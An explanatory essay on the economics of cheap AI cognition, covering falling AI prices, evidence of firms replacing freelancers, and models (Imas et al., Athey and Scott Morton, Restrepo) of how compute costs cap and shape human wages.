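# Cheap machine intelligence and the economic case for differentiating human labour

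## The claim, and the economics needed to judge it

Machine cognition is the reasoning, writing, analysis and planning that AI systems do and companies sell as a service. Before it existed, anyone who needed to check a contract, analyse a market or plan a building project had to do it themselves or pay another person, and that accounted for a good part of what skilled people earned. Some researchers, investors and technology executives now argue that machines will make thinking cheap, that pay for it will fall, and that people will have to live off whatever machines cannot replace.

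Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave an optimistic version of the claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). He called intelligence "a commodity" (in economics, a good whose units are interchangeable whoever supplies them, so sellers compete on price) and said people should prize character, compassion and generosity instead. His evidence is his own success among some sixty colleagues who each know more than he does in their fields, which is weak support for a claim about everybody's wages. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), a position paper, makes the academic case that cheap synthetic work erodes the premium on middle-tier knowledge work, and that verified human presence becomes the scarce resource for some kinds of labour.

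Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People were the only suppliers of high-level cognition. This is a historical claim, and broadly true.
2. Machines now supply it as well. This is empirical, and the answer differs from task to task.
3. The price of cognition therefore falls. Economic logic gives the direction, since new supply lowers a price. Only data can give the size.
4. Pay for human cognition falls with it. This looks like logic, but it holds only where machines replace the human work, and whether they do is an empirical matter.
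5. People must therefore sell what machines cannot replace. This follows from step 4 only if such things exist and buyers want enough of them, which are two more empirical assumptions.

Step 1 needs a small correction. Calculators and accounting software did mental work for decades, and almost every automation takes over something that only people could do before, as Autor and Thompson, both at MIT, point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). Those earlier machines could use only codified knowledge, the kind people can write down and teach, such as a cake recipe. Tacit knowledge comes through practice and is hard to state. A child, for example, learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without reading any physics. Programmers could not write rules for what nobody could put into words, so tacit work stayed with people. AI systems learn from examples and do not need the rules, and Autor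 and Thompson single this out as what is new about AI.

### Exclusive supply and scarcity rent

Before cheap machine intelligence, people as a group were the only suppliers of thinking. Buyers had nowhere else to go, and the number of people able to do a given kind of work could grow only slowly, through schooling and practice. People therefore earned a scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists only because supply is limited. "Human monopoly" is a loose term for this position, because a monopolist is a single seller who can hold back supply to keep the price up, and no such seller of thought ever existed. Accountants, for example, competed with each other, and one who doubled the fee lost clients to the others.

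In *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, Autor (2024) argues that expertise pays only if it serves a valuable purpose and is scarce. Scarcity is why diamonds cost more than water. Autor uses London's black-cab drivers as an example of people whose expertise lost value as it became less scarce. They still know the streets, but satellite navigation has given other drivers a good enough version of the same knowledge.

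*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, illustrates the idea with numbers. It starts with a toy economy of six identical coders, whose output buyers will take in any quantity at a price of 0.30. Together the six make 29.8 units, worth about 8.9, and competition among employers pushes each coder's wage up to a sixth of that, 1.49. Not working is worth 0.25 to each coder, so each earns about six times the least that would get them to work, even though the six are interchangeable and none has market power.

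The model then gains six writers, whose skills mirror the coders', and two coordinators, who help the others work together. Coders and writers now earn 4.15 each. Imas and colleagues next let firms run copies of an AI system at a cost of 1 per copy. The AI is only as capable as the average person working alone. Mixed human teams produce about 13 units per person, while each copy produces about 5 on the paper's formula. But firms can add copies without limit, and they do so until the price of output falls to the copies' cost per unit, roughly 0.20. The coders' and writers' wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, though all fourteen people keep their jobs. Imas and colleagues stress that such results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the example shows that pay can in principle fall sharply even when nobody is laid off and the machines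 are no better than the people.

### Wages, tasks and substitution

In the standard account, a wage tends towards the value of what an extra worker adds. If a third barista brings a café an extra £120 a day after the cost of coffee and milk, the owner will pay at most £120 a day. The phrase "the price of intelligence" can therefore mislead, because employers pay for contributions to output, which depend only partly on intelligence. The coordinators in the DeepMind model are bad at both coding and writing and would earn 0.70 on their own, but they earn 2.41 inside a firm because they make everybody else more productive. The coders' pay rose from 1.49 to 4.13 when the writers arrived, although the coders had not become any better at coding.

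The skill premium is the extra pay that goes with more schooling, ability or experience. In *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson (2024) compare the median annual earnings of crossing guards ($36,370) and air traffic controllers ($137,380). Both jobs consist of preventing collisions, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a day or so, while few people have the training for air traffic control.

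Economists also treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A plumber fixes pipes, but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the problem to the customer, so a machine that does one of these well does not by itself determine what a plumber can charge. Its effect depends partly on how easily the tasks can be separated. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes a model by Garicano, Li and Wu in which AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave the person with a narrower job, while tasks that depend closely on one another stay together. The effect also depends on which task is automated. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that the value of the remaining work rises if automation leaves a job needing more expertise, and falls if it leaves a job needing less.

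All this depends on the distinction between substitutes and complements. Two goods are substitutes if a lower price for one reduces demand for the other, as with margarine and butter, and complements if it raises that demand, as with printers and ink. Cheap machine cognition can lower demand for work it can replace while raising demand for work that people do alongside it. In the standard models, as summarised in lecture slides from MIT (2026), automation first reduces the demand for labour and may then raise wages through complementarity.

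The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers or producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. It is close to zero for left and right shoes, and very high for petrol from two stations on the same corner. If the price of machine thinking halves relative to that of human thinking, firms with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much machine thinking per unit of human thinking, and their spending on machines relative to people will double. With an elasticity of 0.5, they will use only about 1.4 times as much, and their relative spending on machines will fall by about 30%. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

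Imas and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of one half between coding and writing within a firm. A firm that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other then has an overall competence of 1.8, compared with a simple average of 5, because the weaker skill limits the whole. When inputs complement each other in this way, making one cheaper and more plentiful raises the value of the other. The same fall in the price of machine cognition can therefore hurt or help a given worker, depending on the elasticity, which has to be measured.

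Labour share is the fraction of income that goes to pay for work, and it can fall even while wages rise. A bakery that sells £1,000 of bread a week and pays £600 in wages has a labour share of 60%. If new ovens lift sales to £2,000 and wages to £900, the share drops to 45% while the bakers earn 50% more. In the United States, the share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series shows a further fall in the third quarter. Unlike the bakers, American workers also saw their real hourly pay fall in the second quarter, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). But labour share began falling long before generative AI, so its decline is not by itself evidence for the argument.

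### Differentiation

The advice to sell what machines cannot replace is based on an idea from product markets called differentiation, which means offering something that buyers do not regard as interchangeable with what rivals sell. Suppose two neighbouring cafés sell identical coffee that costs each of them £2 a cup to make. If one charges £3, the other can take its customers by charging £2.90, and the undercutting continues until neither charges much more than £2. If one café then adds a garden, and its regulars would pay 80p extra to sit there, it can charge nearly £2.80 and keep them. It can charge this extra only as long as customers care about gardens and the neighbour cannot build one.

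Applied to labour, the idea conflates being different from machines with being different from other workers. A nurse's presence at a bedside may be unlike anything machines provide but much like what every other nurse provides. That difference from machines protects nurses as a group from machine prices, but their pay still depends on how many people offer the same thing, including any displaced professionals who move into the work. The DeepMind coders, by contrast, were interchangeable with one another but earned well because there were only six of them.

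### The Citrini scenario and the Citadel Securities reply

The most widely read recent statement of the argument is a piece of financial fiction, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), published on 22 February and written as a memo dated 30 June 2028. Its co-authors are James van Geelen, Citrini's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* credits Shah with having "spooked the markets". The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices dipped that week. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first dip that a self-published work of fiction helped to cause.

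The story begins with software, where coding agents make it easy to copy any product's features. Differentiation between software companies collapses and they fall into a price war. One large customer wins a 30% discount by threatening to replace its supplier with an AI-built system. Layoffs then spread as companies replace staff with AI. One company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so the total falls from $105 million to $90 million. Laid-off workers spend less, sales weaken, and firms protect their margins by buying more AI, in a loop "with no natural brake". By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. An AI agent at $200 a month does the work of a product manager on $180,000 a year,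 for about a seventy-fifth of the cost.

The essay presents all this as the unwinding of an "intelligence premium", meaning the loss of the scarcity rent on human thinking. Van Geelen and Shah expect parts of the story not to come true, but at the end they step out of the fiction and state that the premium will narrow. They are much gloomier than Huang about the prospects for selling human traits instead. In their story, the typical commission for American home-buyers' agents in big cities falls from 2.5–3% to under 1%, and many prized business relationships turn out to be "friction with a friendly face".

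Two days later, Frank Flight of the market-making firm Citadel Securities replied in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight noted that unemployment was 4.28%, postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and daily use of AI at work was holding steady in surveys. Flight argued that new technologies usually spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again, and that AI's ability to improve itself does not oblige firms to reorganise at the same speed. Compute, the processing capacity AI uses, also costs money, and firms will keep a person where compute costs more. The economist Pascual Restrepo also treats compute as a ceiling on wages. In July, Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, still saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026).

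Flight's best objection is that output cannot boom while total demand collapses, because somebody receives the income from whatever firms produce. Owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they invest the rest or pay it in tax. This accounting is sound, and it weakens the essay's notion of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy. It is less effective against the later part of the story, in which real GDP itself shrinks.

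The reply concedes a good deal on wages. Flight calls the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour "the critical variable" and grants that labour's share could collapse if that elasticity were extremely high. Flight counters that many physical, supervisory and regulatory tasks are costly to automate, that there are problems of trust and liability, and that Microsoft Office turned out to complement office workers when people had feared it would replace them. The Office analogy is weak because Office needed a person at the keyboard, and the two sides disagree about whether AI agents will keep needing one.

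A growing economy also doesn't guarantee growing pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, cites "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head rose but wages stagnated. If something similar happened again, the premium on human thinking could shrink even if Flight is right that there will be no crash.

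## How cheap machine cognition is, and how far it is a commodity

Machine cognition has become much cheaper, but the size of the fall depends on whether one prices a test score, a model or a finished piece of work. The fall is steepest for test scores. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The study covers five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, in mathematics, the hard sciences and games such as chess. For each benchmark, Epoch worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over the past three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later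 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

The cost of matching a given benchmark score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that score, but the rate slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also warn against reading their numbers as exact, since benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

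Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He collected 21,024 list prices per token (AI companies bill by the token, a word or piece of a word) and matched them to a scale of capability built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by about 7% a year, and the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other defensible ways of building the scale give central estimates of the second decline between 29% and 59%.

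All of that decline comes from better models. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, because new models tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass. A firm that always buys the latest model therefore pays roughly the same as before for a better model. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. There was no decline from January to July 2026.

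A 13-fold fall is a fall of 92% a year, so the gap between the two studies is large. This is partly because Epoch follows the cheapest option while Zhu follows the whole market. But even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37% or 57% a year per token, depending on how capable a model must be to count. Another reason is that Epoch measures the price of an answer rather than of a token, as Zhu does, and newer models often need fewer tokens for the same answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. An OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them in April 2025, and a newer one used 5 million to solve about the same share that December. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled.

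### The cost of a finished task

Most paid work takes longer than answering an exam question. AI agents, which carry out jobs in many steps, can be expensive to run because AI often manages harder tasks by working on them for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes the cost of using AI a lasting burden. In reply, Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but expects the expense to be temporary. It estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year. Suppose that rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 when AI could first do it. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The cost of any given task can therefore fall while the cost of the hardest task AI can do rises.

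Buyers have also moved to more capable models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, report that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an earlier working paper by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), estimates the short-run price elasticity of demand at just above one. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut raises use by a little over 10%, and the customer's bill stays about the same.

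It is still unclear whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen across the whole market. Zhu reported a fall in the first version of the paper but later withdrew the claim, because the data were consistent with a rise as well as a fall. This does not contradict Epoch, because Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch counts among the cheapest options.

Two readers' comments under Roodman and Bye's article raise further doubts. One, signed Mira, points out that finished work also needs retries, supporting software and a person to sign it off. If an AI system does $1 of work on a contract and a lawyer spends $40 of time checking it, a 13-fold fall in the price of the AI cuts the total cost by about 2%, from $41 to $40.08. The other, from Nils Lehr, objects that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price is a subsidy.

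### What firms spend when they replace freelancers

Wages depend on how much a machine costs compared with a person doing the same work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) estimates this from the accounts of firms that use Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. The data cover card payments and bank transfers from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens tracked how much the firms spent on freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and with OpenAI and Anthropic. Every firm in the sample was already buying freelance work in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

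Stevens sorted firms by how much they relied on freelancers, reasoning that the most reliant had the most to gain from AI, and compared how their spending changed after ChatGPT's release. By late 2025 the most reliant group had cut freelance marketplaces' share of its spending by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant group, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates about $0.03 of new AI spending for each $1 withdrawn from freelancers.

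The paper describes this as a 20- to 25-fold saving, which would mean four or five cents on the dollar, but three cents is a 33-fold saving. Dividing the rounded changes in spending shares, 0.8 by 15, gives about five cents, or a 19-fold saving. The next most reliant group spent $0.30 on AI for each $1 it withdrew, only about a threefold saving, and Stevens thinks the true figure most likely lies between the two groups. The estimate therefore supports the claim that AI is much cheaper, but not a specific multiple.

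Even that figure may make AI look cheaper than it is. The firms most reliant on freelancers were spending unusually large amounts on them in the quarter Stevens used to sort firms, and some would probably have cut back anyway as projects ended. Their spending was already out of line with other firms' in late 2021, which Stevens acknowledges may be a problem. The three cents also exclude anything a firm pays Google or Microsoft for AI, and the engineers and infrastructure it may need to use AI.

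Stevens cautions that none of this shows AI replacing labour in the economy as a whole, since demand for people who deploy and maintain AI could grow faster than demand for freelancers shrinks. The paper's totals give this caution some support. Freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% of all spending in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies rose from nothing to 2.85%, a gain more than five times as large as the marketplaces' loss. Most of the AI spending must therefore have gone on something other than replacing these freelancers, though we cannot tell from the totals whether it displaced other workers.

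### Interchangeable units

A product can become cheap without becoming a commodity. A commodity has interchangeable units, many suppliers, and a price close to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

Venkatesh Rao, in *Commodity Intelligence*, argues that today's AI is a commodity because of its training data. A new idea starts out strange to almost everybody, then attracts a small avant-garde, and eventually becomes common knowledge. Language models learn mostly from ideas that have reached that last stage. Rao compares the models to portfolios of coal, gold and potatoes, and thinks they are reliable on widely known ideas and fragile beyond them. As evidence that their intelligence depends on this knowledge, he cites the way their performance degrades outside their training data, as that data ages, and when they train on their own output. Rao noticed the problem while building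 a chatbot from his old essays. The underlying model, Claude, kept making the chatbot knowledgeable about subjects that bored him, and he had to add filters based on his own ignorance to make it interesting again.

This account explains well why the output of different models can feel alike. It is incomplete as economics, because sellers who draw on the same public knowledge can still use it differently, as lawyers trained on the same statutes do. It is also hard to test, because Rao says that OpenAI's solution to an 80-year-old mathematical problem rested on ideas mathematicians had spent those 80 years digesting, and something similar could be said of the solution to almost any famous problem.

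Open-weight models are the best candidates for interchangeable units of machine cognition, because their developers publish the trained model and any company with the hardware can run it. But He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested six such models at competing hosts and found that the same model could differ sharply in quality, speed and availability. One host's copy performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Hosts that charged more were reliably faster, but not reliably better in quality. Buyers therefore still have to test what they receive, because they can't rely on a standard grade as wheat buyers can.

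Different models suit different jobs, and Demirer and colleagues found that no single one dominates across uses. They also found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet in a passage quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, they report that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. Switching between models there is easy, and *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps commonly use several at once. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that they do not include large enterprises with negotiated contracts. If even these buyers pay ten times as much for some models as for others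 with similar scores, the models are not interchangeable to them.

### Suppliers, compute and marginal cost

Machine cognition has many sellers. Zhu's price data include 3,208 models from 86 providers, and Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leaders. But few companies can afford to compete at the top. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

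Compute is also scarce. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, even though capacity is growing quickly. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, and according to one of its October headlines, the buildout could support more agents than the United States has workers. While the shortage lasts, chip owners can earn the kind of scarcity rent that human thinkers used to earn, and prices can stay above the cost of running the models. This may be one reason Zhu found no price fall in early 2026, though Zhu did not test it.

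AI companies do not publish their marginal costs, so the evidence on margins is indirect. Several hosts can offer the same open model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. If closed models cost about as much to run, a tenfold price gap would mean very large margins. But part of the gap may reflect higher running costs or qualities that benchmarks miss. Some companies may also be holding prices down to win customers. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets simple per-token pricing as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Consumers pay far less than AI is worth to them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year more to Americans than they pay for it, and most of the tools are free or nearly so.

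The Toulouse economists expect the market to split, with low-value users taking cheap open models and high-value users staying with premium ones. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found much the same pattern. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. That may well protect the companies, but if they have to keep cutting the price of last year's abilities, they are selling those abilities much like a commodity, whatever they charge for the newest ones.

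The argument about wages does not depend on AI being a full commodity. The AI spending that Stevens counted went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not cut-price suppliers, yet the firms still appear to have saved a great deal. Market power matters more for who receives the savings than for whether there are any.

### Competition or monopoly

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that imports its AI. The country has two sectors, both selling only at home, and only one can use AI. When firms in that sector adopt AI, they stop employing one group of workers altogether. Athey and Scott Morton call these workers unskilled, though the logic would be much the same if they were analysts. The displaced workers move to the other sector, where each extra worker adds less than the last, so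 their wages fall.

Suppose a unit of output costs $100 to make the old way and $50 with AI sold at cost. If AI suppliers compete, the cost drops to $50, prices fall, and new firms enter with new products. The country as a whole gains under fairly mild conditions, but the displaced workers' real wages typically fall. Workers whom the AI-using firms still need may gain, though they can also lose if automation is nearly complete.

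A monopolist will charge as much as it can without driving firms back to the old method. The displaced workers now accept lower wages, so the old method costs perhaps $80 a unit instead of $100, and the monopolist raises its fee until a unit made with AI costs just under $80. Customers get a much smaller price cut, and the extra $30 a unit goes abroad. The displaced workers do not get their jobs back, since AI is still slightly cheaper than they are. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm": cheap AI first cuts these workers' wages, and more expensive AI then raises their cost of living. Firms do not respond to the higher price by rehiring workers, as they would in more standard models, because each firm here adopts AI either completely or not at all.

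The effect on the whole country is given by a formula. When the supplier charges only for use, real income with AI relative to real income without it is

(old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (new income ÷ old income)^(1 + α/(σ − 1)),

where α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, σ measures how readily customers switch between its products, and income is measured in units of the other sector's output. Take α = 0.5 and σ = 3. If competition halves unit costs and leaves income unchanged, real income rises by 41%. If a monopolist lets unit costs fall by only 20% and payments abroad help to reduce income by 15%, real income falls by about 9%. The income figures are made up for illustration, whereas the full model determines income and costs together.

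The supplier can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access, which keeps some firms out of the market and leaves customers with less variety. If a government caps only one of the two charges, the supplier will raise the other.

The model fits the United States less well, because several of the largest AI companies are based there and their profits stay in the country. Athey and Scott Morton reply that the importing country can also represent one where AI profits stay at home but do not circulate widely. Their assumption of a monopoly supplier matches today's market less well than their assumption that AI is imported. A supplier cannot hold the price at $80 if an open model does the job for $55, and they suggest that open models might restrain the leading companies' prices. Open models give buyers the least protection when only one or two models can do the work well.

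## How the cost of compute limits what human thinking can earn

Once a machine can do a job, employers have no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost. This wage ceiling depends on how much compute the job takes and on what else that compute could produce. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines the consequences if AI can eventually do every job. Restrepo works at Yale and sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. The chapter is pure theory and does not estimate when any of this might happen.

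### Restrepo's model

Restrepo divides the economy's work into many kinds and labels each kind ω. The total amount of each is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) ÷ α(ω).

Here L(ω) is the amount of work people do, Q(ω) is the compute that firms assign to the work, and α(ω) is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. If matching an hour of human translation takes 10 units of compute, 50 units match five hours. Where machines cannot do the work, α is infinite. Output depends on all the kinds of work together and has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

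Restrepo assumes that total compute grows without limit and that α, the compute needed to replace a unit of human work, eventually settles at a finite number for every kind of work. The chapter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the second condition. This includes physical work, where "compute" covers both the computing and the energy that run robots. Restrepo treats the "human touch" as a higher α, because machines need extra compute to make up for it. AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate everything, but firms may still leave a job to people if the compute would be worth more elsewhere.

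The chapter's main distinction is between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. It is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include food, energy, logistics and science. The supplementary examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists. These lists are only illustrative, and some choices are debatable. For instance, Restrepo counts policing as a bottleneck but judges' work as supplementary, and it is hard to see how policing would work for long without courts.

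Machines end up doing at least some of the work in every bottleneck. To see why, suppose an economy tries to reserve one bottleneck, such as running the power grid, for people.

1. The workforce is finite, so people can supply only a limited amount of grid work.
2. Total output keeps growing anyway. Even if firms just divided their compute evenly among all kinds of work, output would grow at least in proportion to compute.
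3. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of an extra hour of grid work must then rise without limit.
4. A machine could do that hour with α units of compute. What those units produce elsewhere does not keep rising, because with fixed technology an extra unit of compute adds no more than the one before it.
5. At some point the hour of grid work is worth more than anything else the α units could produce, and firms move compute to the grid.

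People may go on working at the grid, but they are no longer its only source of labour. Supplementary work can continue to be done only by people, because its value may never rise high enough to justify the compute needed to automate it.

### From replacement cost to wages

Once machines do part of a job, a person who does one unit of it frees α units of compute for other uses. If an extra unit of compute yields A units of output, the person's work is worth A × α, and competition between employers pushes the wage to that level. People who can do several kinds of work earn most in the kind that would take machines the most compute. In the long run, therefore,

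wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker.

People in supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than the compute needed to do that work would cost. If they earned more, firms would automate it. In Restrepo's long run, the advice to find a niche that machines have not entered therefore leads people to work that stays human only because they do it cheaply.

A small example shows how wages reach this limit. Suppose that an economy needs only analysis and negotiation, and that its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. Machines do all the analysis, using one unit of compute for each unit of analysis. The workforce can supply one unit of negotiation, which would take machines 10 units of compute.

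| Total compute | Output | Value of one more unit of compute (A) | Cost of replacing the workforce (10 × A) | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 90 | 15.8 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 10% |
| 990 | 158 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1% |

At first, replacing the workforce with machines would cost ten times what the workers earn, so firms leave negotiation to people. As compute grows, machines do more analysis, which makes each negotiation more valuable and raises wages. But extra compute also becomes less valuable, so the cost of replacing people falls. It equals their wages when the economy has 10 units of compute. From then on, firms use machines for both analysis and negotiation, and wages stop rising.

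The workers' labour is now worth 10 units of compute. That is 10% of the total when machines supply 90 units, and 1% when they supply 990. The workers' pay has not fallen, but its share has shrunk because the rest of the economy has grown. Restrepo proves that the labour share tends to zero in this way for any production function with constant returns to scale, however the economy combines different kinds of work.

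To suggest how small the human share could become, Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that they might one day perform 10^54. On these figures, today's computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so the human share would still be very large. But the estimate of present capacity dates from 2023, and a machine does not have to imitate a whole brain to do a job. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of leading models at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. This is a better guide to α than brain comparisons, although one running copy of a model is not equivalent to one employee.

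### Why total wages can still rise

Restrepo also shows that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. With constant returns, they would produce 1% of the old output, all of which went to workers. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which equals their wages. If the zone produced more than that, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the group's wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as what it could produce in the zone.

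This holds for the workforce as a whole, but not for every worker. The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute, so it does not guarantee that wages will stay above today's level. Restrepo describes two extreme paths. In the first, which the table illustrates, machines could do the work early on, but compute is too scarce to use them for it. Machines then take over each person's tasks starting with those that need the least compute, wages change gradually, and total pay rises throughout.

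In the second case, compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms. Suppose the economy in the table reached 90 units of compute before any machine could negotiate. Workers would then earn 4.74, half of an output of 9.49. Once a machine could negotiate, output would jump to 15.8 and wages would fall to 1.58. The two-thirds of their pay that workers lost was a scarcity rent. People whose work is automated last can therefore earn very well for a time and then take a sudden pay cut, and Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply along such a path.

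This also helps to reconcile Restrepo's result with *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, in which Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse once automation is complete. In their model, wages fall from a peak reached while some work was still beyond machines, so they can fall a long way without dropping below their pre-AI level. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If people can always move on to more complex tasks and automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If automation outpaces capital accumulation, wages can fall well before machines can do everything.

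### What moves the ceiling

In Restrepo's model, the falling price of machine cognition lowers the ceiling on a worker's wages only if the price falls faster in that worker's field than elsewhere. Suppose the compute needed for every kind of work drops to a quarter. Replacing the negotiators then takes a quarter as much compute, but each unit of compute also produces four times as much, so their wages stay at 1.58. If the requirement falls only for negotiation, from 10 units to 2.5, their wages halve to 0.79. We therefore can't tell from the 13-fold annual fall in the cost of achieving a given test score alone whose wages might fall, or by how much.

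Scientific progress can raise the ceiling on wages. In the second part of the chapter, Restrepo lets machines do research as well. Output is then multiplied by a stock of knowledge, which grows at the rate of compute growth divided by β. The faster new ideas become harder to find, the higher β is. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, knowledge grows by 10% and output by 30%. Restrepo does not spell out what this means for pay, but the same formula implies that wages grow with knowledge, by 10% a year in this example. Labour's share of output still tends to zero, because output grows faster than wages. The wage in the table is constant because technology is held fixed.

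### Comparative advantage

The usual defence of human work is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if that other person does every task better.

Suppose a machine can produce 100 reports or 10 care plans in an hour, while a person can produce 1 report or half a care plan. The machine is far faster at both. But in the time it takes to write one care plan, the machine could have written 10 reports and the person only 2, so the person should write care plans. As long as machines write some care plans too, a care plan sells for the same as 10 reports. The person therefore earns the price of 5 reports an hour by writing care plans, compared with 1 by writing reports. An hour of machine time earns the price of 100 reports, twenty times as much as the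 person earns. Restrepo's formula gives the same wage, since a machine needs a twentieth of an hour to write the half a care plan that a person writes in an hour.

Restrepo explains that if reports and care plans were both bottlenecks, machines would write some of each, although many people expect comparative advantage to lead to complete specialisation, with people writing all the care plans. Under complete specialisation, reports would multiply while the number of care plans stayed fixed, and the imbalance would make it worthwhile to move some machines to care plans. A large enough trading partner produces both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

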